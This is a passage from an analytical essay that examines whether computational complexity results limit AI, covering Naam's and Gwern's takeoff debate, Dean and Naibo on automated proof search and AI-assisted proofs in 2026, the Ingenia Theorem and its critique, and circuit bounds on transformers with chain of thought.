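The novelist Ramez Naam made a well-known version of this argument in early 2014, in two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross. He argued against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI leaves people behind almost at once by improving itself or designing its own successors. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the posts at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam's evidence came from computational chemistry, where modelling molecules is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. The work grows much faster than the size of the problem, and even the fastest and least accurate methods need work proportional to the square of the size.

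Naam then supposed that designing a mind is similar. Let a mind of level *I* take *I*² units of work to design, and let a designer manage as many units as its own level. The team of people who build the first AI counts as level 1. If that AI is twice as intelligent as the team, it can do 2 units of work, so the best mind it can design has a level whose square is 2:

√2 ≈ 1.41

That is about 70 per cent of the designer's own level, and each generation would be duller than the last.

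This calculation is mistaken, because by the same rule the team could design only a level-1 mind, and the level-2 AI would never have existed. Gwern adds that an AI could always match itself by making a copy. Naam's second post used a better rule, in which a level-1 designer can produce a level-2 mind. Designing a level-2 mind takes 4 units of work under the square law, so the team must be able to do 4 units in the time available. A level-2 AI can do 8, enough to design a mind of level √8, or 2.83. If each generation has the same amount of time, the next ones reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83, approaching a limit of 4. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence prevents a runaway.

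The exponent of 2 is a guess, and the middle column of the following table shows that the ceiling depends heavily on it. The right-hand column also drops the assumption that every generation has to design its successor from scratch in one attempt of fixed length. Suppose instead that designers can build on earlier work, and that a designer of level 1 does one unit a year. Under the square law, going from level 1 to level 2 takes 3 more units, or 3 years. Going from 2 to 4 takes 12 more units, or 6 years at two units a year, and going from 4 to 8 takes 12 years. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but there is no ceiling.

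| Exponent | Ceiling if every generation starts from scratch | Time for each doubling if work accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 times the original team | 4 times as long as the one before |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times as long |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1.4 times as long |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 1.07 times as long |
| 1 | none | the same |
| 0.9 | none | 0.93 times as long |

Naam also thought that the difficulty might grow exponentially, which would make progress very slow in either version. Nobody has measured which row of the table is closest to the truth. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes the same two possibilities for AI software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the returns to research exceed a certain threshold, and more time if they fall below it. All such models are crude. *Takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy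 model*, which questions whether self-improvement would be exponential, acknowledges that its model "abstracts away everything that is interesting" about designing an AI.

Naam's curves also assume fixed resources, apart from hardware improvements that the AI itself makes. But an AI that earns money, or whose owners have money, can get more computers. Gwern points out that the same relationship can be used to calculate how much computation each doubling needs. That amount rises steeply, but it limits intelligence only if the supply of computers runs out.

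Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, compared the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying probabilities that nobody knows. Naam's argument and LeCun's formula for compounding errors are also calculations with guessed inputs. Even if Naam guessed right, a ceiling of 4 would mean an AI four times as capable at AI research as the entire team that built it. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, the early writers on runaway AI, did not require endless growth. Gwern notes that improvement that stops well above the human level would be enough for what they had in mind.

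### Gwern's reply, premise by premise

Gwern rebuilt the argument as a series of explicit steps. The result is broader than what Naam wrote, because it covers everything an AI might do and not only the design of better AIs. It has five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except when they are small.
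3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, AI will not change the world much, even when it is better than people at everything. Gwern accepts the logic but rejects or doubts every premise.

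The first two premises treat results about exact answers in the worst case as though they described ordinary tasks. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but researchers have found the shortest possible tour for one case with 85,900 cities. They calculated lower bounds on tour length, which let them rule out tours without listing them. For example, every tour enters and leaves each city once, so its length is at least half the sum of every city's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Solvers use much tighter bounds of this kind. If every tour that contains a certain link must be longer than a tour already found, the solver can discard all of them at once.

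These limits also show how good a tour is when nobody knows the best one. By 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. On a trip of 10,000 kilometres, that would be a detour of less than 5 kilometres, which is too small to matter to a delivery company.

Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, turned out similarly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and in simplified mathematical models, finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. By 2022 the company had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

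AlphaFold contradicts no theorem. The hard cases in the proofs are chains constructed to be hard, whereas evolution selected the chains in living cells, most of which fold reliably within minutes. AlphaFold also does not simulate the physics that Naam had called intractable. It learned from more than a hundred thousand experimentally determined structures and from comparisons of related proteins in different species. It is much less useful for proteins with no stable shape.

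Against the third premise, Gwern argues that complexity classes ignore constant factors. They describe how the work grows as problems get larger, but two agents who face the same growth can still differ a millionfold in speed, and one of them can also buy more hardware. With a thousand times more computation, an agent can handle problems about 32 times larger if the work grows with the square of the size, and 10 times larger if it grows with the cube. If the work doubles with every added element, the agent can handle only about 10 more elements. Speed and hardware therefore help little when growth is exponential, and for those problems Gwern's case has to rest on typical inputs and approximate answers.

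The fourth premise fails wherever agents compete. A horse that runs a fraction of a second faster wins the whole prize, and a shipping company that plans its routes 1 or 2 per cent better can undercut rivals whose profit margins are only a few per cent. Gwern also notes that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, yet the extra neurons had enormous consequences for the planet.

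Small advantages also accumulate, contrary to the fifth premise. In 2016 the best chess program's rating implied an expected score of 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If we ignore draws, the program would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Even someone who wins only 55 per cent of rounds will win a contest of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Anyone who has a champion Go program can also copy it, whereas training a human champion takes at least fifteen years. This advantage does not depend on solving larger problems.

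Gwern also discusses Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who argued that people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". But machines can outdo people with imperfect methods, as long as those methods are better than ours. Myhrvold's own examples of what machines already did well were chess and Go. Go on boards of any size is NP-hard, yet AI beat the world's best players. It did not have to solve the game, because its opponents could not solve it either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, made the same point about P ≠ NP, which would plausibly restrict human brains as well as computers.

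### Where hardness results still count

Gwern concludes that complexity classes show at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent. Some complexity theorists who accept all the caveats find this too dismissive. Learning that a problem is NP-hard should make us less confident that anyone will find a fast method for it, and many problems are as hard in practice as in theory. Nobody can work out the result of perfect play from an arbitrary Go position, and well-designed ciphers have survived decades of attack. Predicting chaotic systems far ahead may be impossible for any AI, and some political events may be chaotic in this sense.

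Approximation does not always help either. The near-perfect tours described earlier rely on ordinary geometry, in which a detour through a third city is never a short cut. If distances can be arbitrary, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P = NP. The proof starts from a question known to be NP-hard, which is whether a round trip of *n* towns can visit each town once using only existing roads. Suppose two towns are a distance of 1 apart if a direct road joins them, and a million times *n* apart if not. If the round trip exists, the shortest tour has length *n*, and any tour that leaves the roads is more than a million times as long. A fast algorithm that always came within a factor of a million of the shortest tour would therefore answer the NP-hard question.

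A hardness theorem about exact answers to the worst inputs is therefore weak evidence about an AI's prospects. The evidence is stronger if the theorem also covers approximate answers, or if there is good reason to think that typical inputs are hard. Even then, the result may rule out less than it seems to. A strong cipher can stop an AI from decoding a message by calculation, but not from reading it some other way. Gwern cites the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. They showed the American National Security Agency stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post and tapping the cables between data centres, so a target's security seldom depended on how hard the mathematics was.

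None of this establishes that AI will improve itself quickly. Gwern's reply rebuts a supposed proof that designing better minds must be hard in practice, but the task could still be hard.

### Dean and Naibo on the search for proofs

Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, applied complexity theory to one particular activity, the discovery of mathematical proofs. They are philosophers, and their argument is much more careful than the ones about intelligence in general. It has three premises, here slightly shortened:

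- **P1.** Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the formal complexity of deciding which statements are provable accurately measures how difficult it is.
- **P2.** For the axioms that mathematicians normally use, that complexity is high.
- **P3.** If a problem has high complexity in this sense, then deciding arbitrary instances of it is inherently difficult on any computer that people can build.

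They conclude that AI "will not lead to a substantial reduction" in the difficulty of finding proofs. They think the task is hard for people and machines for the same reason, and they do not claim that people have an advantage.

The second premise is solid. A computer can list every proof from the axioms one after another, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If a statement has no proof, the search never ends, and Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no algorithm can detect every such case.

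Some weaker systems are decidable, but that helps less than one might hope. Dean and Naibo recall a result that Michael Rabin presented in 1974 about statements that use addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can decide all of these. But for any such algorithm, from some length *n* onwards, there is always a statement of that length on which it needs more than

2^(2^(*cn*))

steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number. When *cn* is 10, this is already a number with more than 300 digits.

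Dean and Naibo acknowledged a weak point, which is that all of these results concern arbitrary statements, and the questions mathematicians choose to study might be much easier. They wrote that it would be "highly germane" if automated techniques had already resolved a longstanding open question, or were about to. In 2024 they knew of no high-profile question whose resolution could reasonably be credited to computers, so they examined lesser successes. One was the Robbins problem in algebra, for which a program found a 13-line derivation in 1996. The successful run took eight days. Another concerned whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with *a*² + *b*² = *c*². In 2016 a program showed that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes.

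Dean and Naibo argued that two features of these results explain why successes of this kind, present or foreseeable, do not count against their conclusion. First, the programs used brute force, generating and testing candidates without regard to what the mathematics was about. Second, the questions had a simple logical form, called Σ₁, in which a statement is true if some object passes a finite check, so a search can settle the statement by finding that object.

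### The mathematics of 2026

Two years later, AI began to resolve famous questions. Williams (2026) describes the sequence in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites 377, most of them from a single prompt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude.

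The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within a day. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the expert-checked version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several independent proof checkers then accepted every step. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that one checker was not enough because, earlier in the year, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such software. Breitner had therefore written a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

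Dean and Naibo's list of high-profile open questions included both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, so AI has now done what they said would be highly relevant. Their description of what automated methods can do no longer holds either. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every whole number passes a certain computable test. A search could refute it by finding one number that fails, but checking numbers one by one could never prove it.

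The statement "there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" has the simple Σ₁ form, since a computer can check a proof. But the same statement about any theorem ever proved also has this form, so the form can't be used to tell easy questions from deep ones.

"Brute force" poorly describes how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. A blind search would never have got past the first few lines, because there are more possible texts of a hundred characters than atoms in the observable universe. Torres describes months of repeated work under expert guidance, and cites a number theorist's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. A defender could stretch "brute force" to cover any process that proposes ideas and tests them, but the term would then also cover what human mathematicians do.

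The theorems that Dean and Naibo cite still hold, and P2 and P3 remain true. Church and Turing's result guarantees that nobody will find a procedure that decides, for every statement, whether it has a proof. There will always be infinitely many open questions, and some short provable statements will have no proof short enough for any computer to store.

The second half of P1 fails. The formal complexity of deciding provability has been the same since 1936 and will stay the same whatever tools mathematicians use, so it cannot measure how much a new tool helps them. In 2026, many questions that people actually ask became much easier to answer without any change in that complexity. The October batch is better evidence of this drop in difficulty than the Riemann hypothesis, because getting a result from a single prompt takes far less human effort than months of guided work.

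The successes do not show that AI can now solve every question mathematicians care about, because companies announce what their systems solve and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed. But experts have been poor at predicting which problems AI would not solve. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Professional-level forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that any further problem from the same prize list would be solved by the end of the year.

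A narrower version of Dean and Naibo's conclusion may still hold if the goal is understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but they cannot yet explain why. Leading mathematicians, in an open letter written before the proof appeared, described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual insight. But complexity theory gives no reason to think that insight will stay out of reach, since Dean and Naibo's theorems are about whether proofs exist and how long they take to find.

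In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) accepts AI's achievements in mathematics but doubts that other sciences will follow. He argues that mathematics was always going to suit machines because it consists of applying formal rules, while physics and biology depend on experiments in a messy world. Myhrvold, by contrast, had expected hard mathematics to be a refuge for human workers. Frank's point about experiments is the stronger of the two, and AlphaFold, which needed decades of laboratory measurements to learn from, partly supports it. But the obstacle he describes is a shortage of data, and no theorem about intractable problems determines how much data a task requires.

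## Has it been proved that human-level AI cannot be learned from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) presented the Ingenia Theorem, which is about learning from data. They believe it puts human-level AI out of reach for decades at least. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. They claim that nobody can find such a program by machine learning, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

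### Dr. Ingenia's task

The theorem is named after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details. Dr. Ingenia can also freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm that behaves roughly as people do.

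In the formal version, Dr. Ingenia receives a whole number *K* and a way of drawing samples from a distribution *D*. The task is to find a program of length at most *K* whose algorithm *A* satisfies, with probability at least δ(*n*),

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that *A* does something human in a situation drawn at random from *D*. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing.

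| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *s* | A situation, written as a string of *n* zeros and ones |
| *B* | The set of all possible behaviours, also written as strings |
| *B*ₛ | The behaviours that people might show in situation *s* |
| *A*(*s*) | What the algorithm does in situation *s* |
| *K* | The length of the longest program that fits into Dr. Ingenia's memory |
| ε(*n*) | The margin by which the algorithm has to beat guessing |
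| δ(*n*) | The probability with which the learning method has to succeed |

Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they do not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose *n* is 100 and 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human, so guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/*n*², an algorithm that succeeds 1.01 per cent of the time would pass, and the learning method could fail to find such an algorithm in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the requirement this weak, because a proof that even this is intractable would seem to cover every more ambitious goal.

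### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

Their proof relies on a problem that they call Perfect-vs-Chance. It concerns a distribution of strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a length limit *k*. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

- **Perfect.** Some fast program of length at most *k* gives the correct label every time.
- **Chance.** No program of length at most *k*, fast or slow, is correct with a probability of more than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

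If *n* is 10,000 and *c* is one half, the margin in the second case is 1/2^100, which no experiment could detect. The two cases could hardly be more different, yet Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. (The proof uses random choices, so the conclusion that no fast method exists depends on a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Most specialists believe that one too.)

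Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call its strings "situations" and its labels "behaviours", and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the learning method many times on samples from this distribution. Each run produces a program.
4. Test every program on fresh samples and keep the most accurate one.
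5. If it is noticeably better than guessing, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run has some chance of finding one that beats guessing. Even if that chance is only 1 in 10,000, about 46,000 runs give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. In the chance case, no program of the permitted length beats guessing noticeably, so the method cannot produce one. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance fast, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem.

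### Two meanings of *D*

Step 2 only renames the strings "situations" and the labels "behaviours". *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identified this as the central flaw. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published the objection in 2026.

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, however, *D* can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, and the paper's appendix requires a learning method that works "regardless of the distribution". An AI company would need only a method that learned human behaviour, even if it failed on everything else, and the proof does not rule that out. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, which theorists have known in outline since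 Valiant's work in 1984.

The distributions in Hirahara's proof look nothing like human behaviour. Hirahara uses a random secret bit as the label and splits it into shares so that certain groups of shares are enough to recover the bit and all other groups give no information about it. Hirahara then encrypts each share with its own key, and the encrypted shares make up the string. A program can determine the label only if it contains the keys to a sufficient group of shares.

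Guerzhoy tested the proof by substituting other tasks, such as classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with labels for the objects in them. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, every step of the proof still holds, so it would also prove that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. But Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a neural network to classify these photographs in 2012.

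It is logically possible that they succeeded at an intractable task by luck. Guerzhoy therefore adds a task that is certainly easy, separating images with an average brightness below 128 (on a scale from 0 to 255) from brighter ones. A learner only has to average the pixels and find a cutoff, which takes few examples. By the proof's reasoning, this task would be intractable too.

Brightness is easy to learn for images of any size. This answers a possible objection from van Rooij and colleagues, that ImageNet photographs have a limited size whereas their theorem concerns situations of growing length. They also require a programming language that can express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar devices, to exclude trivial algorithms. This requirement restricts the language but not the distribution, and any language that rich can also express a brightness test.

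According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. This restriction excludes some distributions, but not random gibberish, which a computer can also sample quickly. The proof still needs the assumption that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn, and van Rooij and colleagues gave no argument for that.

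### The limit on program length

Hirahara's paper also reveals a problem with *K*. In Hirahara's hard cases, a string's label depends on whether it has an odd or even number of ones in certain positions. If those positions are the first, second and fourth, the string 1011 has two ones in them, so its label is 0. The learner must work out which positions count, and each example gives it one equation about them. A computer can solve such equations quickly by Gaussian elimination, a standard method for simultaneous equations. As Hirahara points out, this makes it easy to find a rule that fits the data. Deciding whether a short program can express such a rule, however, is NP-hard.

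A program for such a rule just has to mark whether each position counts, so it only needs to be slightly longer than the string. A learner with that much memory would succeed on every distribution in Hirahara's construction. These distributions are hard only if Dr. Ingenia's program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Large language models have billions of parameters, which makes them much longer than almost any text people give them.

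Van Rooij and colleagues informally describe the chance case as one where "there exists no program that can work better than chance", but the formal definition rules out only programs up to a certain length.

When Hirahara wrote, nobody had proved that learning is NP-hard without a tight limit on length. Such a proof would also settle a famous open question by showing that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, some are hard on average. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) still called the connection between learning and NP-hardness "elusive", though it found a way around one of the known barriers. Theorists can prove hardness without the limit if they assume that certain kinds of cryptography are secure. Van Rooij and colleagues could base their theorem on this assumption instead, which most experts would accept. The theorem would then not depend on *K*, but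 it would still concern arbitrary distributions, so Guerzhoy's objection is more serious.

### What a learner assumes in advance

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and then show that no learning method is suited to it. The second step is difficult because of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

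The "no free lunch" theorems explain why a learner needs such a bias. They imply that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on examples it has not seen. For example, if a learner has seen the labels of six of the eight three-bit strings, the other two labels can be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever it guesses, it gets one of the two right on average over these four possibilities, which is no better than tossing a coin.

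This does not rule out learning, because nobody needs to learn all possible rules. If the label always equals the first bit, a learner that tries simple rules first will get both remaining labels right, while one that prefers complicated rules may get both wrong.

A bias that suits one task can be useless for another. Gaussian elimination learns an odd-or-even rule about 1,000 bits from little more than 1,000 examples, while neural networks trained in the usual way tend to fail at such rules. Gaussian elimination fails on photographs, where neural networks do well. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image and so does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of it.

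Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write mostly produce words. This structure is a reason not to treat human behaviour as an arbitrary distribution, but it does not prove that machines can learn it. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved human-level AI impossible, but does not claim that it is achievable and accepts that engineers may never find a suitable bias.

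Children provide some evidence that a suitable bias exists. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, with brains whose basic structure evolved. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then some feasible computation does this. But children also learn by acting and asking questions, and their success does not show how to build the same bias into a machine.

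### Do people carry out arbitrary algorithms?

A defender of the theorem might reply that human behaviour does contain the hard distributions, because people can carry out any algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues mention the common assumption that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. Such a person could work through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a scrambled string. Nobody knows how to learn these functions from inputs and outputs alone. If people's hash calculations are part of *D*, then part of *D* is apparently unlearnable.

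Guerzhoy found several difficulties with this reply. People have little working memory, so they would have to write down intermediate steps. The learning problem may become much easier if the data include those steps, and if they don't, failure to learn is weak evidence about human-level AI. In Guerzhoy's example, a person encrypts messages with a secret list of random digits, and nobody can predict the messages unless the list is among the data. An AI system's failure to predict them would not count against it, because other people cannot predict them either.

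It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms or only ones that somebody has already described. Programmers have published code for the common hash functions, so a system that has read the code can run it without having to infer the function from examples.

The low bar in the definition is another problem for this reply. Suppose that 1 per cent of human behaviour were unlearnable calculations. A system that failed at all of them but otherwise behaved like a person would easily beat guessing, so it would solve AI-by-Learning. The problem as defined would be intractable only if nearly everything people do were unlearnable. A defender could raise the bar and require success on every kind of behaviour, but would then have to explain why human-level AI must be able to predict hash values from examples when people cannot.

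### Is the result a lower bound?

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that their idealised conditions yield "a reliable lower-bound" on the real difficulty of making human-like AI. They argue that if the task is intractable for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who have noisy data and imperfect methods.

This would follow if every change from the real task made Dr. Ingenia's task easier. Perfect data and free choice of method make it easier, but Dr. Ingenia has to succeed on any distribution that a computer can sample fast, while real engineers have to succeed only on human behaviour. Guerzhoy concludes that the result is not a real bound, because van Rooij and colleagues simplified the task in some ways without showing that they had not made it harder in others. Similarly, if no locksmith can open every lock ever made, even with perfect tools, it doesn't follow that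 nobody can open the lock on a particular front door.

The tight limit on program length also makes the task harder. So does the rule that Dr. Ingenia can learn about human behaviour only by sampling it. Real engineers can also use textbooks and brain research, and they can let a system practise and correct its mistakes.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless apply the theorem to existing systems, inferring that these "fail to meet the low standard" of the theorem and do not capture human behaviour even approximately. But that standard requires only a slight improvement on random guessing, and current language models easily meet it. They answer a large share of everyday questions sensibly, whereas a random string of 200 letters is practically never a sensible answer.

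The definition concerns what happens as situations become longer and longer, so success with questions of ordinary length does not contradict the theorem. For the same reason, the theorem does not predict failure at any particular length, and it cannot show that today's systems fall below the standard.

Van Rooij and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems that looked human-like differed from people under stricter tests. Those experiments are evidence about the systems tested, and would be equally good evidence without the theorem. But van Rooij and colleagues go on to say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". On this view, no test result could count against the theorem's application to real systems, because a human-like result would only show that the test was too easy.

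The claim also covers parts of the mind, such as language, perception and reasoning. If engineers could both learn each part fast and combine the parts fast, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem supposedly rules out. This inference is valid, but it rules out only doing both, not either one alone. It also has the same gap as the original claim, because it assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition as a whole.

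### From theorem to headline

Every restatement of the theorem went beyond what the proof supports, some further than others. The 2024 press release quoted Guest on the limits of computing power, and ScienceBlog republished it under its own headline. Van Rooij restated the result in a 2026 Radboud University release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

| Where | Wording | What changed |
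|---|---|---|
| Theorem | "AI-by-Learning is intractable" | In the proof, this concerns learners that must cope with any distribution. |
| Abstract | Creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" | Human cognition replaces arbitrary distributions, and the restriction to learning disappears. |
| Press release, 2024 | "There will never be enough computing power to create AGI using machine learning" | The restriction to machine learning returns, but the claim now covers all time and the world's natural resources. |
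| ScienceBlog's headline | "Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever" | Machine learning disappears again, and "impossible" replaces "intractable". |
| Press release, 2026 | AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition" | The claim is about training again, and it appears as something earlier research has established. |

The claim changes most between the theorem and the abstract, so the exaggeration began in the paper itself, not with journalists or the university's press office. Elsewhere in the paper, van Rooij and colleagues are more cautious about time and call human-like AI astronomically unlikely "within the next few decades or so". Guest's later statement about computing power requires an estimate of how much computing a human-level system would need. An NP-hardness proof contains no such estimate, so it gives no amount to compare with the world's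 resources.

Guerzhoy's objection had been public since 2024, but the 2026 release does not mention it. The release accompanied a paper in which van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems. Part of that warning does not depend on the theorem. Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anybody understood what caused the tides. A system could likewise predict what people do, even perfectly, without explaining why they do it.

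## Does a proved limit on a language model limit the system built around it?

The Ingenia Theorem was about human-level systems that nobody has built, but other theorems are about the language models that companies already sell. People cite these theorems to argue that the products can never calculate reliably or stop hallucinating (stating falsehoods with confidence).

Most of these theorems describe a model, the trained network that receives a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Customers use a system, which also includes software that runs the model repeatedly and may let it keep notes, search the web, run programs or pass its answer to a checker. A limit on the model applies to the system only if none of these additions gets around it.

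### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, one layer at a time. The designers fix the number of layers in advance, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of calculation before it produces its next token, whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand. A longer prompt only adds work to each round.

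Theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that answer immediately tend to place them inside TC⁰. The proofs generally assume that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, as they do on real chips.

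TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting numbers, as well as the odd-or-even task that Minsky and Papert's perceptrons couldn't do. But it probably excludes some simple tasks with many consecutive steps. One example is working out where a ball hidden under one of five cups ends up, given a list of swaps between pairs of cups.

Results David Barrington published in the 1980s imply that this task is among the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper, but only slowly, as inputs get longer. Most theorists believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer inside TC⁰ can follow the ball through arbitrarily long lists in a single pass. With four cups, however, the task is inside TC⁰.

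The limit applies to arbitrarily long lists of swaps. A network could handle a list of limited length by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds are enough for more than a million swaps. If each round took four layers, a model with 80 layers would have enough depth for any list that a person is likely to type. This doesn't show that training would lead a model to use this method.

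### Writing out the steps

A person who loses track of the ball can write down its position after every swap. A language model can do the same by generating intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, which becomes part of its input. To write each new line, the model needs only the previous line and the next swap. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 easy steps, and the number of layers no longer limits how many swaps the model can track.

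In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. The table combines their results with others listed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The letter *n* is the length of the input, and the transformers are idealised.

| Number of intermediate steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
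| About log *n* | Nothing that needs more than a very small working memory |
| About *n* | Every yes-or-no task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² steps on a standard machine |
| A fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, the class with fast algorithms |
| No limit | Anything that an algorithm can compute |

Li and colleagues proved a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). With *T* intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. The limit therefore holds for a single pass but not for a model that can write intermediate steps before it answers.

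These results show what a transformer could do with the right parameters but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not whether training will find them. Errors are also more likely to accumulate over a long chain of thought, as in LeCun's argument, unless the model notices and repairs them.

Written steps do help in practice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found the single D. Counting is inside TC⁰, so the circuit bound does not explain DeepSeek-V3's failure. One likely cause is that the model received the word in four chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters.

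A system that can run programs depends even less on the depth of its model. The model only has to write a few lines of code that track the ball, and an ordinary processor then works through the swaps.

### Sikka and Sikka on agents

Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little or no human help. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that agents based on language models cannot correctly perform, or even check, tasks above a modest level of complexity. Their argument starts from the cost of running a transformer, which they put at about

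*N*² · *d*

operations, where *N* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The cost does not depend on what the prompt asks. On their computer, a small Llama model always used about 109 billion operations for a prompt of 17 tokens, whether the subject was renewable energy or an equation.

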